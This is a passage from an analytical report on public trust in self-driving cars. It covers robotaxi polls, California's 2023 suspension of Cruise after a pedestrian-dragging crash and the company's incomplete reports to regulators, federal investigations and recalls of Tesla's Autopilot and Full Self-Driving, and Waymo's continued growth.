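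Gallup's results also point to a long decline in perceived safety. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that 28% of Americans in 2018 thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars, compared with 19% in October 2025. Yet the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19%, and the share expecting driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%.

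### What the newest polls measure

Recent polls differ on how many Americans would refuse a ride in a driverless car. The figure was 53% in AAA's 2025 survey, according to My Central Oregon. *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (Marist Poll, 2025) reports that 56% of respondents in July said they were unlikely to try a self-driving taxi "such as Waymo". *More than 70% of American voters say they wouldn’t use robotaxis* (Molla, 2025) gives a figure of 71%, from a May survey of 8,000 voters by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report (EVIR), a market-research group. EVIR's August figure was about the same, according to *As Tesla and Google’s Waymo move forward with autonomous driving* (Molla, 2025). The 18-point spread is wider than the change after the Tempe crash and probably comes mostly from differences in how the questions were worded and who was surveyed.

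*Most people still don’t want anything to do with robotaxis* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that in EVIR's March 2026 survey, 53% said they would not ride in a robotaxi and another 26% chose "not currently considering it", for a total of 79%. Because of how the answers were worded, comparing only the 53% with the earlier 71% could misleadingly suggest a big improvement.

The same survey suggests that much of the reluctance has little to do with crashes. When EVIR asked people to assume that robotaxis were "100 percent safe", 42% still said they would never consider using one. Offered a choice between a perfectly safe robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver, 12% chose the robotaxi and 56% chose the human driver. A $5 discount raised the robotaxi's share only to 19%. Some respondents may not have believed the assumption. If most of them did, though, many people would be unwilling to ride even if robotaxis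 had a perfect safety record, and a crash would not change their decision.

Job loss is another concern. The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* describes a University of California San Diego analysis of 4,631 adults in Pew's survey panel. About 85% expected widespread use of driverless cars to cost jobs, and more than 70% thought the cars were a bad idea for society or were unsure. Although the study appeared in 2026, HealthDay (2026) notes that Pew collected the answers in late 2021, when more than 60% said they would probably or definitely avoid riding in one. The study therefore doesn't show whether fear has changed since then.

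Bishop reports that in Pew's February 2026 survey, 7% of adults said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, and another 16% somewhat comfortable. J.D. Power likewise found that fewer than one in four consumers were comfortable. Americans are not unusual in their wariness. In *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, YouGov found that Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities it polled, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

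### Waymo and Tesla by name

EVIR's March 2026 survey came closest to comparing trust in two robotaxi companies. EVIR showed 2,081 consumers the crash records of Tesla's and Waymo's robotaxis. Hawkins reports that afterwards 87% were concerned about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis, 69% were less likely to consider riding in one, and 72% had less confidence in Tesla as a company.

People evidently trust a firm less when shown its poor safety record. But Hawkins gives no matching figures for Waymo, so the survey does not show how large the gap in trust is. It also does not show whether reading about Tesla's crashes made people warier of Waymo too. Few people compare the two records before choosing a taxi, so the reaction is probably weaker in ordinary life.

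Indirect evidence suggests that Tesla's reputation differs from that of driver assistance in general. Drivers' trust in driver assistance has been rising, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Yet in Molla's August 2025 report, about half of Americans thought Tesla's Full Self-Driving should be illegal, although it too requires driver supervision. They may distrust Tesla itself, or they may take the product's name literally and think the question is about a car that needs no driver. In the March survey, 81% agreed with a judge's ruling that Tesla's names for its systems were misleading.

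### People who have ridden and people who have not

Pew found a gap in comfort between past riders and everyone else that was far bigger than any change AAA recorded after a crash. Gallup found that riders were also more likely to consider driverless cars safe and to want one. But these riders were disproportionately men, aged 18 to 49, college-educated and well paid, and some of those groups were already keener on the technology.

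Riding in a robotaxi does not seem to convince people that it drives better than a human. In a J.D. Power study, nearly 60% of riders said that a robotaxi drives no better than a human, the same share as among people who had never used one. Riders may be comfortable because the trip was pleasant or uneventful, even if they don't think highly of the technology's safety. If so, a fatal crash might not contradict anything they believed.

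People who live near robotaxis are also more accepting of them. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports an EVIR survey of more than 3,000 consumers, in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. About 30% of parents in those areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere. Seeing the cars every day may reassure people, but residents of the cities Waymo chose to enter may also have been more open to robotaxis from the start.

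Use of driverless taxis has grown throughout this period of distrust. When Herzberg died, no company ran a driverless taxi service open to the general public. By January 2026, Waymo was giving nearly half a million paid rides a week, according to Kothari. Its customers are still a small minority even where it operates. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% of Los Angeles County residents had recently used an autonomous ride-hailing service. Fear could therefore rise nationally without reducing Waymo's ridership.

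People who would never ride in a driverless car can still object to having them on their streets. San Diego's transit board filed a protest with California's utilities regulator to slow Waymo's arrival and win some local control over it, The Star reports. A city councillor who chairs the board's taxi committee spoke of lost jobs as well as safety. In August 2026, the regulator approved a service area for Waymo that includes San Diego.

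## Cruise's suspended permit and the regulator's trust in a firm

Uber had few paying passengers to lose in 2018, but Cruise was running a taxi service when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its permits on 24 October 2023. The suspension stopped all of Cruise's driverless rides in the state that day, and passengers had no say in the decision. The DMV acted because a Cruise car had dragged an injured pedestrian along the street, and because it believed that Cruise had failed to tell it about the dragging.

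Most of the detail comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for and published in a filing to another state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors about what Cruise told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent studied how the car behaved. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, so its account of the meetings comes mainly from Cruise's side.

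### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the signal. She paused in front of a human-driven Nissan, which hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise car with no passengers ran over her 2.9 seconds later. The Cruise car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

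Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But the Cruise car then stopped for less than a tenth of a second and set off again with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent traced this to two errors:

- Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was visible to the laser sensors that helped the software locate a collision. The software concluded that she was beside the car. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it tried to pull over.
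- The car was already in the outermost lane, which was where it was supposed to stop. Its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it kept going.

The car finally stopped because one of its rear wheels was turning differently from the others, and the software treated this as a fault. Exponent said an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

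### What Cruise told officials

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct this, and the company showed journalists a video that ended before its car reached the woman. The executives did not yet know that the car had dragged her. An engineer described the dragging on an internal channel at 3:45 a.m., and staff received the full 45-second video at 6:28 a.m. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging by the time Cruise began briefing officials that morning.

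Cruise planned to let the "video speak for itself" and then answer questions. In three of the day's four briefings, including those for the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. In the fourth, the video played without trouble, and San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials noticed the car moving off again and asked about it.

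The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. CalMatters (2023) reported that Cruise said it had shown the complete video several times, but that the California Highway Patrol, whose officers were at the meeting, backed the DMV. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but considered the dispute irrelevant because Cruise's staff should have described the dragging in words. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague had expressed relief afterwards that the DMV had not noticed.

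According to Bloomberg News, the DMV learned of the second movement from NHTSA. The DMV asked Cruise for the video on 10 October. Three days later Cruise showed officials a different recording, which lacked the camera angles that showed the dragging most clearly. It uploaded the full video only after they objected. At a meeting on 16 October, officials accused the company of misleading them. A Cruise vice president who spoke to a Highway Patrol official that evening told colleagues that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate". She thought she had repaired the relationship, but the DMV suspended the permits eight days later.

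### Bad driving and bad reporting

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds for stopping Cruise's passenger service. It found the cars unsafe for public use, because a car that pulls over with a person underneath may also respond badly to other incidents involving pedestrians. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing that manoeuvre. A companion order with the same title (2023) stopped driverless testing for similar reasons, but Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver.

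It is hard to know whether Cruise would have lost its permits over the driving failure alone, because that failure was also what Cruise had left out. Some signs suggest that the lost trust mattered a great deal. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted. On 16 October, a DMV official indicated to Cruise that the department wanted to close the matter before moving on to the company's expansion plans. A week later, a consultant passed on word from the governor's office that the DMV was angry because it did not believe it had seen the full video. However, these accounts reached Quinn Emanuel through Cruise, and the DMV may have needed 11 days to prepare a legal order.

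Federal authorities handled the two failures separately. NHTSA began investigating the driving on 16 October, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise said the new version would have kept the car still after the collision.

The reporting failure led to a criminal case. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October, but its written report that day left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash. The rules required details of what happened after the crash. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024 for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

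That admission conflicts with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. The law firm had attributed the incomplete reports to lawyers who misunderstood the rules and left the work to a paralegal. The admission does not settle what happened in the DMV meeting, but it is better evidence about the federal reports than an inquiry Cruise commissioned, even though companies sometimes admit to a charge to avoid a trial.

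### Why a permit is such a strong threat

The woman was a third party, and according to Karpoff, a firm loses little business when it harms third parties. That was irrelevant here because the DMV's order prevented Cruise's passengers from riding even if they wanted to. The case therefore provides no evidence about how many would have left by choice. In Savage's model of airline safety, the threat of suspension raises the cost of a crash to the firm even if no customer cares about the victim.

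The order took effect immediately. Cruise could request a hearing, but that would not delay the order. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the California DMV said there was "no set time" for the suspension to end. To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies and explain why it had not initially shared complete data. A company has a strong reason to avoid such a suspension, because it must keep paying its engineers while earning nothing from driverless rides.

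A regulator cannot follow every robotaxi, so it depends on the company's own data. One driving error is evidence about one part of the software, whereas one misleading briefing casts doubt on everything else the company has reported. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator is 90% sure a company is open with it. An open company would leave out a fact this important after 5% of serious incidents, by mistake, and a secretive company after 60%. After one such omission, the regulator's confidence should fall to

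(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 43%

The regulator now has reason to doubt Cruise's evidence that the fault is fixed, so it may not restore the permit quickly even if the repair is sound.

The threat of suspension deters only failures that the regulator is likely to discover, and the DMV learned of this one from another agency. Suspension can also do harm if the cars it removes are safer than the human drivers who replace them. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, objected at the time that a human driver had caused the accident.

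### Fines, and the end of Cruise's taxis

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services, suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers soon after the DMV acted. Within days, Cruise also paused its driverless cars in the rest of the country, where California's orders did not apply. Fortune (2024) attributes that pause to the DMV's decision.

The fines and the settlement came later.

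| Date | Paid to | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The injured woman | Reportedly $8m–$12m | Her injuries |
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Incomplete information and misleading public comments |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5m | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Federal court case | $500,000 | False report |

Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 in January 2024. The September settlement also required Cruise to give NHTSA a plan for better reporting, according to CarPro's *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million for Falsifying Crash Records*. The criminal case ended in a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

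All three fines punished Cruise for what it had reported, not for dragging the woman. Together they came to about $2.1m, less than a thousandth of the $3.48bn operating loss that *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes* (Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, 2026) gives for Cruise in 2023. Fines of that size would hardly affect how much a company spends on honest reporting, but the risk of losing its permits would.

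Vogt resigned in November 2023, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce in December. The company resumed driving in Phoenix the following spring with humans behind the wheel. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it.

The suspension surely contributed to General Motors' decision to give up on robotaxis, because it kept Cruise from running a driverless service for more than a year while Waymo expanded. But Cruise was already losing billions of dollars before the DMV acted in late 2023, and General Motors might eventually have made the same decision even without the crash.

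### Whether Waymo suffered

On the morning of the suspension, Vogt phoned the DMV's director to try to prevent it. "Is this what we want to do for the industry?" he asked. His question implied that punishing Cruise would hurt every developer. Some officials hoped the suspension would lead to tighter limits on all of them. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu repeated his call for the CPUC to reverse the "unlimited expansion" of autonomous vehicles. Rival developers mostly described Cruise's troubles as self-inflicted.

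The DMV treated the failure as specific to Cruise. KQED reported that its order did not affect Waymo, the only other company the CPUC had authorised in August to expand driverless taxi service in San Francisco. The CPUC put a Waymo request to expand its service area on hold in February 2024 but approved it on 1 March, so any extra caution caused by Cruise's failure delayed Waymo only briefly.

Waymo's ridership then grew enormously. The first three figures below are the company's own.

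| When | Waymo rides per week |
|---|---|
| 2023, before Cruise's crash | About 10,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| January 2026 | Nearly 500,000 |

Waymo's main services in 2023 were in Phoenix and San Francisco. By the end of January 2026 it also carried passengers in Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. In September 2026, its record month in California, it averaged about 357,000 rides a week in that state alone.

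These numbers rule out a large and lasting loss of business at Waymo, but not a smaller one. Waymo might have grown faster if a Cruise car had never dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's exit also left its San Francisco passengers with only one robotaxi company, and their move to Waymo could have hidden the loss of riders who had become afraid.

AAA's polls also show little sign of a broad scare, since fear of self-driving cars was slightly lower in 2024 than before the crash. Replies to Cruise's posts on X were less reassuring for its rivals. Testa and colleagues classified about 15% of the discussion in late October as scepticism, such as doubts that the cars were ready for cities, and 7% as a preference for another company, such as Waymo. However, people who reply to a company during a scandal are an unusual group, and many may never have taken a robotaxi.

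Vogt's assumption therefore fits this case poorly. This is likely in part because passengers could see that the DMV had stopped one company's service and left the other's running, even though they could not inspect either company's software.

### Waymo's own incidents

Waymo has had failures of its own since then. It recalled its software at least four times between February 2024 and December 2025:

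- In February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed.
- In June 2024, after a car hit a utility pole.
- In May 2025, because of collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.
- In December 2025, because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

A software recall is much less disruptive than a suspension. The company files a notice and updates its cars, which can then keep carrying passengers.

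On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and that the company had contacted NHTSA the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation, but Waymo kept operating in California.

Waymo's openness may explain why regulators treated it differently from Cruise, but the Santa Monica collision was also far less serious than Cruise's, and the car did not make the child's injuries worse by driving on. A regulator may also find it harder to suspend a company that hundreds of thousands of people use each week. There are too few cases to separate these explanations. A fair test would need two similar crashes, one that the company reported fully and one that it did not.

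Waymo kept expanding after these incidents. Its California rides grew by half in the year to September 2026 despite the summer dip, and the CPUC let it expand to new cities. Rides grew more slowly than in 2024, as one would expect of a much larger service.

### What companies say afterwards

Testa and colleagues examined all 29 posts that Cruise published on X between the crash and June 2024, along with 433 public replies. Cruise posted nothing on the day of the crash, and the next day it published three posts that blamed the Nissan's driver. It posted most on 24 October, the day of the suspension, and soon afterwards stopped posting for almost five months. When it resumed in March 2024, it wrote mainly about new technology and the changes it was making. The researchers classified none of the 29 posts as an apology.

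Software rated 59% of the replies positive, 21% negative and 20% neutral. Replies were favourable in October, turned negative in April 2024 after the long silence, and then recovered. Testa and colleagues suggest that defensive messages can work early in a crisis, while it is still unclear who is to blame.

There are good reasons to doubt that the defensive posts worked. Cruise's early posts did not mention the dragging, so people who replied to them were reacting to an incomplete account. More than 60% of the replies came on two days, 24 and 27 October, which leaves few from the period when the defensive posts were supposedly working. The software also classified each reply by matching its words to a list, so it might have counted a reply saying the writer no longer trusted Cruise as an expression of trust. Testa and colleagues describe the links between posts and replies as associations,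 which don't prove that one caused the other.

Blaming the Nissan may have pleased people on X, but Cruise's preoccupation with doing so badly damaged its standing with the DMV. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were so fixed on correcting the news reports that they neglected to tell regulators the rest of what happened in the crash.

Experiments can test the effect of a company's response more directly. In *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (2026), Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues showed 163 British participants an animated journey in a self-driving car that ended in a cyberattack. Participants then read four statements describing either a good or a bad response by the company, and rated their trust and their willingness to use a self-driving car from 0 to 100. Each average below combines the groups that read the same kind of response.

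| Rating after the attack | Good response | Bad response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the company | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| Trust in the car | 44 | 25 | 19 |
| Trust in any self-driving car | 47 | 35 | 12 |
| Willingness to use any self-driving car | 49 | 36 | 13 |

A bad response hurt the company most, but it also reduced trust in other self-driving cars. Before the experiment, participants rated their willingness to use one at 50 on average. Afterward, the rating was almost the same among those who read about a good response, and 14 points lower among those who read about a bad response to the same incident. So a company could lose customers because of how a competitor handled an incident.

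The company's preparation made much less difference. Before the attack, some participants read that the car scored 4.8 out of 5 stars for its readiness for cyberattacks, and others read that it scored 0.8. A low score reduced initial trust in the company, but the score had no significant effect on trust after participants saw the attack and read about the response. This is discouraging for a company deciding whether to invest in prevention, although some participants did not understand what "cyber" meant. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues defined the term in follow-up experiments in Britain and Japan, and found broadly similar patterns in the two countries.

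A cyberattack differs from a crash like Cruise's because an outsider causes it, which makes the company partly a victim. The participants also had no other self-driving car to compare with the one in the animation, whereas San Franciscans in late 2023 could still see Waymo's cars every day. That may be why Cruise's poor response did so little visible harm to Waymo.

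## Tesla Autopilot: investigations, recalls and sales

American regulators have been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance systems almost continuously since August 2021, but Tesla has kept selling cars equipped with them. Its customers could therefore decide whether to stay or switch to another make, whereas Cruise's passengers never had that choice because California took its driverless cars off the road.

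Besides Autopilot, Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that also handles city streets, including junctions and traffic lights.

### What investigators found about Autopilot

NHTSA opened its investigation after 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it moved to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. By then it had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, which injured 15 people and killed one, according to Fortune (2022). On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, too late to help a driver who was not already watching.

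NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 reported crashes. It set aside 489, mostly because the data were poor, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully in use. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency report that closed the investigation, sorts the other 467 into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The Tesla drove into something in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
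| The driver switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators were able to use video and vehicle data from 109 of the crashes to estimate when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Most drivers braked in the last second or not at all.

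NHTSA put much of the blame on Autopilot's design. The drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks and still crashed. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with a system that did so much of the driving. Correcting the steering by hand switched off Tesla's automatic steering, which discouraged drivers from helping to steer, while the other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. NHTSA also thought the name Autopilot encouraged people to trust the system too much.

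The investigation did not establish whether Autopilot crashes more often than human drivers. Tesla's cars usually report a crash automatically only if it triggers an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record.

### A recall by software update

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had equipped with Autopilot. In its recall filing, which NHTSA published, Tesla said it was willing to act to resolve the matter while "not concurring with the agency's analysis." It sent the cars an over-the-air software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended Autopilot for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

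NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened an inquiry the same day into whether the remedy worked. It had already identified 20 crashes in updated cars. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). In one test with the camera obscured, the agency found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports.

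Nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without the update, so twenty crashes do not prove that it failed. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began investigating.

### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has since opened several inquiries into FSD and related features.

| Subject | Evidence | Latest known step |
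|---|---|---|
| Warnings in glare, fog and dust | Nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents under review | Questions sent to Tesla in July 2026 |
| Traffic violations, such as running red lights | 80 reports by December 2025 | Deadline for some of Tesla's answers extended to February 2026 |
| Tesla's reporting of crashes | – | Still open in March 2026 |
| Remote parking (Smart Summon) | Infrequent, minor incidents | Closed by April 2026 |

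The first is the most advanced. FSD relies entirely on cameras, because Tesla began moving away from radar in 2021, so it has to detect when its cameras are impaired and warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

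The crash that killed a pedestrian happened in November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing the update the next day. The agency believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to report too few crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars. In its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency demands internal messages about a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks may show what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras.

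The inquiry into traffic violations began in October 2025 with 58 reports, including 14 crashes, according to Carrier Management (2025). It covers about 2.9 million cars. By December the number of reports had reached 80, and EVMagz reports that 62 of these were complaints from Tesla drivers. Tesla asked for more time in January 2026 because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to an extension notice from NHTSA (2026). The inquiry appears to have had no outcome by December.

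Electrek counted three federal investigations of FSD running at once in March 2026. The inquiry into Tesla's parking feature ended more quickly. Carrier Management (2026) reports that NHTSA closed it after Tesla improved the feature through software updates.

Fatal crashes have continued. In June 2026 a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that driver assistance was on (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further cases in federal records that November, but redactions in those records limit what the public can learn about the crashes. A buyer who waited for official findings before judging Tesla would have waited years and might still have learned little about a particular crash.

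### The Benavides verdict

A Florida jury ruled on an April 2019 crash in which George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot and bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded about $43m in compensation and $200m in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage.

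Tesla's case is now before a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total from $243m to about $172m. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a cap in Florida law. A Florida Senate bill to restrict such claims against makers of driver-assistance systems stalled in March. The appeals court appears not to have ruled as of December 2026.

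The original award is equivalent to about $120 for each car in the 2023 recall, which is not much for a carmaker. If each of the 13 fatal crashes in NHTSA's count led to a similar award, the total would be about $3.2bn, or some $1,550 per car. Most cases will not end that way, but the legal threat, which is separate from any reputational penalty, depends heavily on how many victims win in court.

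### What buyers and investors did

Tesla's shares were down about 2% in premarket trading the day after news broke of the 2016 Florida death, according to Fortune's *Tesla Shares Aren’t Slipping as Bad as Expected After Autopilot Fatality* (2016). RBC Capital Markets analyst Joseph Spak called the crash more of a "headline risk" than a real one. The 2% figure doesn't account for movement in the wider market, so it is weak evidence of any loss.

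In spring 2018, after the deaths in Tempe and Mountain View, the car-shopping company Autolist asked 1,326 consumers which company they trusted most to bring a self-driving car to market. Tesla came first with 32%, ahead of Toyota with 15% and Uber with 6%. Fewer than 1% chose Waymo, and 27% trusted no company. Morris cautions in *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech?* that Tesla may have won because it was the most familiar name, and that the survey did not mention Waymo's connection with Google. There was also no comparable survey from before the crashes, so Tesla could have lost a good deal of trust and still come first.

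In April 2021, YouGov tracked opinion of Tesla from the day before news broke of a crash linked to Autopilot.

| Score | 18 April | 26 April |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (whether people had heard about Tesla) | 20.0 | 29.4 |
| Buzz (whether what they had heard was positive or negative) | 9.8 | −2.6 |
| Impression (whether they felt positive or negative about Tesla) | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| Reputation (whether they would be proud or embarrassed to work there) | 18.6 | 17.9 |

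The large fall in Buzz mostly shows that people had heard bad news. The fall in Impression was less than half as large, but it is better evidence that some of them thought less of Tesla. Eight days is too short to tell whether they also stopped buying its cars.

Tesla reported delivering about 500,000 cars worldwide in 2020, 936,000 in 2021 and 1.81 million in 2023. NHTSA was investigating Autopilot for most of that period. The growth rules out a collapse in demand, but it is poor evidence that Tesla lost no buyers. Tesla was opening factories, and in 2021 its sales depended mainly on how many cars it could build, so waiting customers could replace any who dropped out. In 2023 it cut prices sharply, which could have hidden a loss of trust. Many of the cars also went to countries where NHTSA's investigation got little news coverage.

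Car sales are an indirect measure of trust in automation, because someone can buy a Tesla and never switch Autopilot on. A more useful measure would be how many owners pay for FSD, and how far they drive with it before and after a well-publicised crash. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla which cars had an active FSD subscription and how many miles its fleet had driven each month in each mode since July 2024. Those figures, combined with records of which owners bought another Tesla, would be a much better test of trust than total sales.

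### Why demand may have held up

The public can blame the human driver, rather than Tesla, for a crash involving Autopilot. Tesla's recall filing describes the driver as the operator of the vehicle, responsible for its movement at all times. Awad and Levine's experiments suggest that the public often agrees. The Benavides jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to parties other than Tesla. So there is decent evidence that people blame drivers, but none of it shows that this is why they kept buying Teslas.

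The convenience of software recalls probably matters less. Tesla had updated 1,821,966 of the recalled cars, or 90%, by its first quarterly report, and almost 99% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few owners had to visit a workshop, and some may hardly have noticed the recall. But most studies of traditional car recalls, which did send owners to a workshop, also found little effect on share prices. Software updates may matter more to the manufacturer, because a cheap repair lowers the cost of a design mistake.

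Owners' experience is a more convincing explanation. NHTSA linked 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, about one for every 156,000 recalled cars. Even if the true number were ten times higher, nearly every owner would know Autopilot only as a system that works. Shapiro described this problem, in which customers rarely discover a safety fault by using the product. The explanation also fits the rise in drivers' trust in driver assistance, although the AAA Foundation's surveys covered all makes. The 62 complaints about FSD show that some owners saw it make mistakes, but they may have kept using it.

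Driving without incident can also encourage automation complacency, as in Uber's test car, so the experience that keeps customers loyal may contribute to later crashes.

Owners who want broader evidence have often had to rely on Tesla's own statistics. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, complained to NHTSA that Tesla had promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete figures. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous Tesla critic Motorhead (2026) calculated that crashes with airbag deployments rose faster than miles driven. In the first nine months of 2026, such crashes increased by 186% to 414 on city streets and by 160% to 536 on highways. But the share of miles driven in cities had grown from 36% to 42%. Because city driving is harder, this shift could raise the overall crash rate even if the software had not become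 worse.

Another proposed explanation is that investors value Tesla for its future in autonomous driving. This could explain why the share price held up, but not why people bought the cars. Even for the share price, the explanation is incomplete. If investors expect most of Tesla's profits to come from robotaxis, signs of unsafe software should worry them more than they would worry investors in an ordinary carmaker. So Tesla's investors must also believe that the faults can be fixed or that regulators will be lenient.

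### The fall in 2025

Tesla's deliveries fell from 1.79 million in 2024 to 1.64 million in 2025, and its reputation suffered too. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, spent the early months of 2025 running a cost-cutting programme for President Trump, and protesters gathered outside Tesla showrooms, so these declines may not be a delayed reaction to the crashes.

The timing suggests that safety was not the main cause of the fall in sales. Deliveries in the first quarter of 2025 were already 13% lower than a year before, and the robotaxi launch, the Benavides verdict and the inquiry into traffic violations all came later. Besides politics, other influences included the changeover of Tesla's factories to a new version of the Model Y that quarter and growing competition from Chinese manufacturers.

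Safety may still have played some part. People who dislike Musk may pay more attention to Autopilot crashes, and people already worried about Autopilot may need only one more reason to leave Tesla. Researchers could try to separate the effects of politics and safety by comparing groups of owners. If politics drove the losses, they should be concentrated among owners who oppose Musk's views, whether or not they use FSD. If safety drove them, owners who had followed the crashes should have left in greater numbers, whatever their politics. Polls comparing Tesla's robotaxis with Waymo's have the same problem, because respondents' opinions of Musk may affect their opinions of his cars.

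### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025 in about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat. Within days, NHTSA was looking into apparent traffic violations, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Kothari reports that by January 2026 Tesla was preparing to enter seven more cities.

Crash reports accumulated as the service grew. In July 2026 Tesla filed four more, including one it classified as a collision involving a remote operator, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. The Cybercab, a fully autonomous car, entered service that autumn and had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*.

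A count of eight crashes is hard to interpret without knowing how far the cars drove, how serious the crashes were and who caused them. Some reported incidents are not what most people would call a crash. In Dallas in September, a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Motorhead found that robotaxi crashes, like those with FSD, were rising faster than miles driven.

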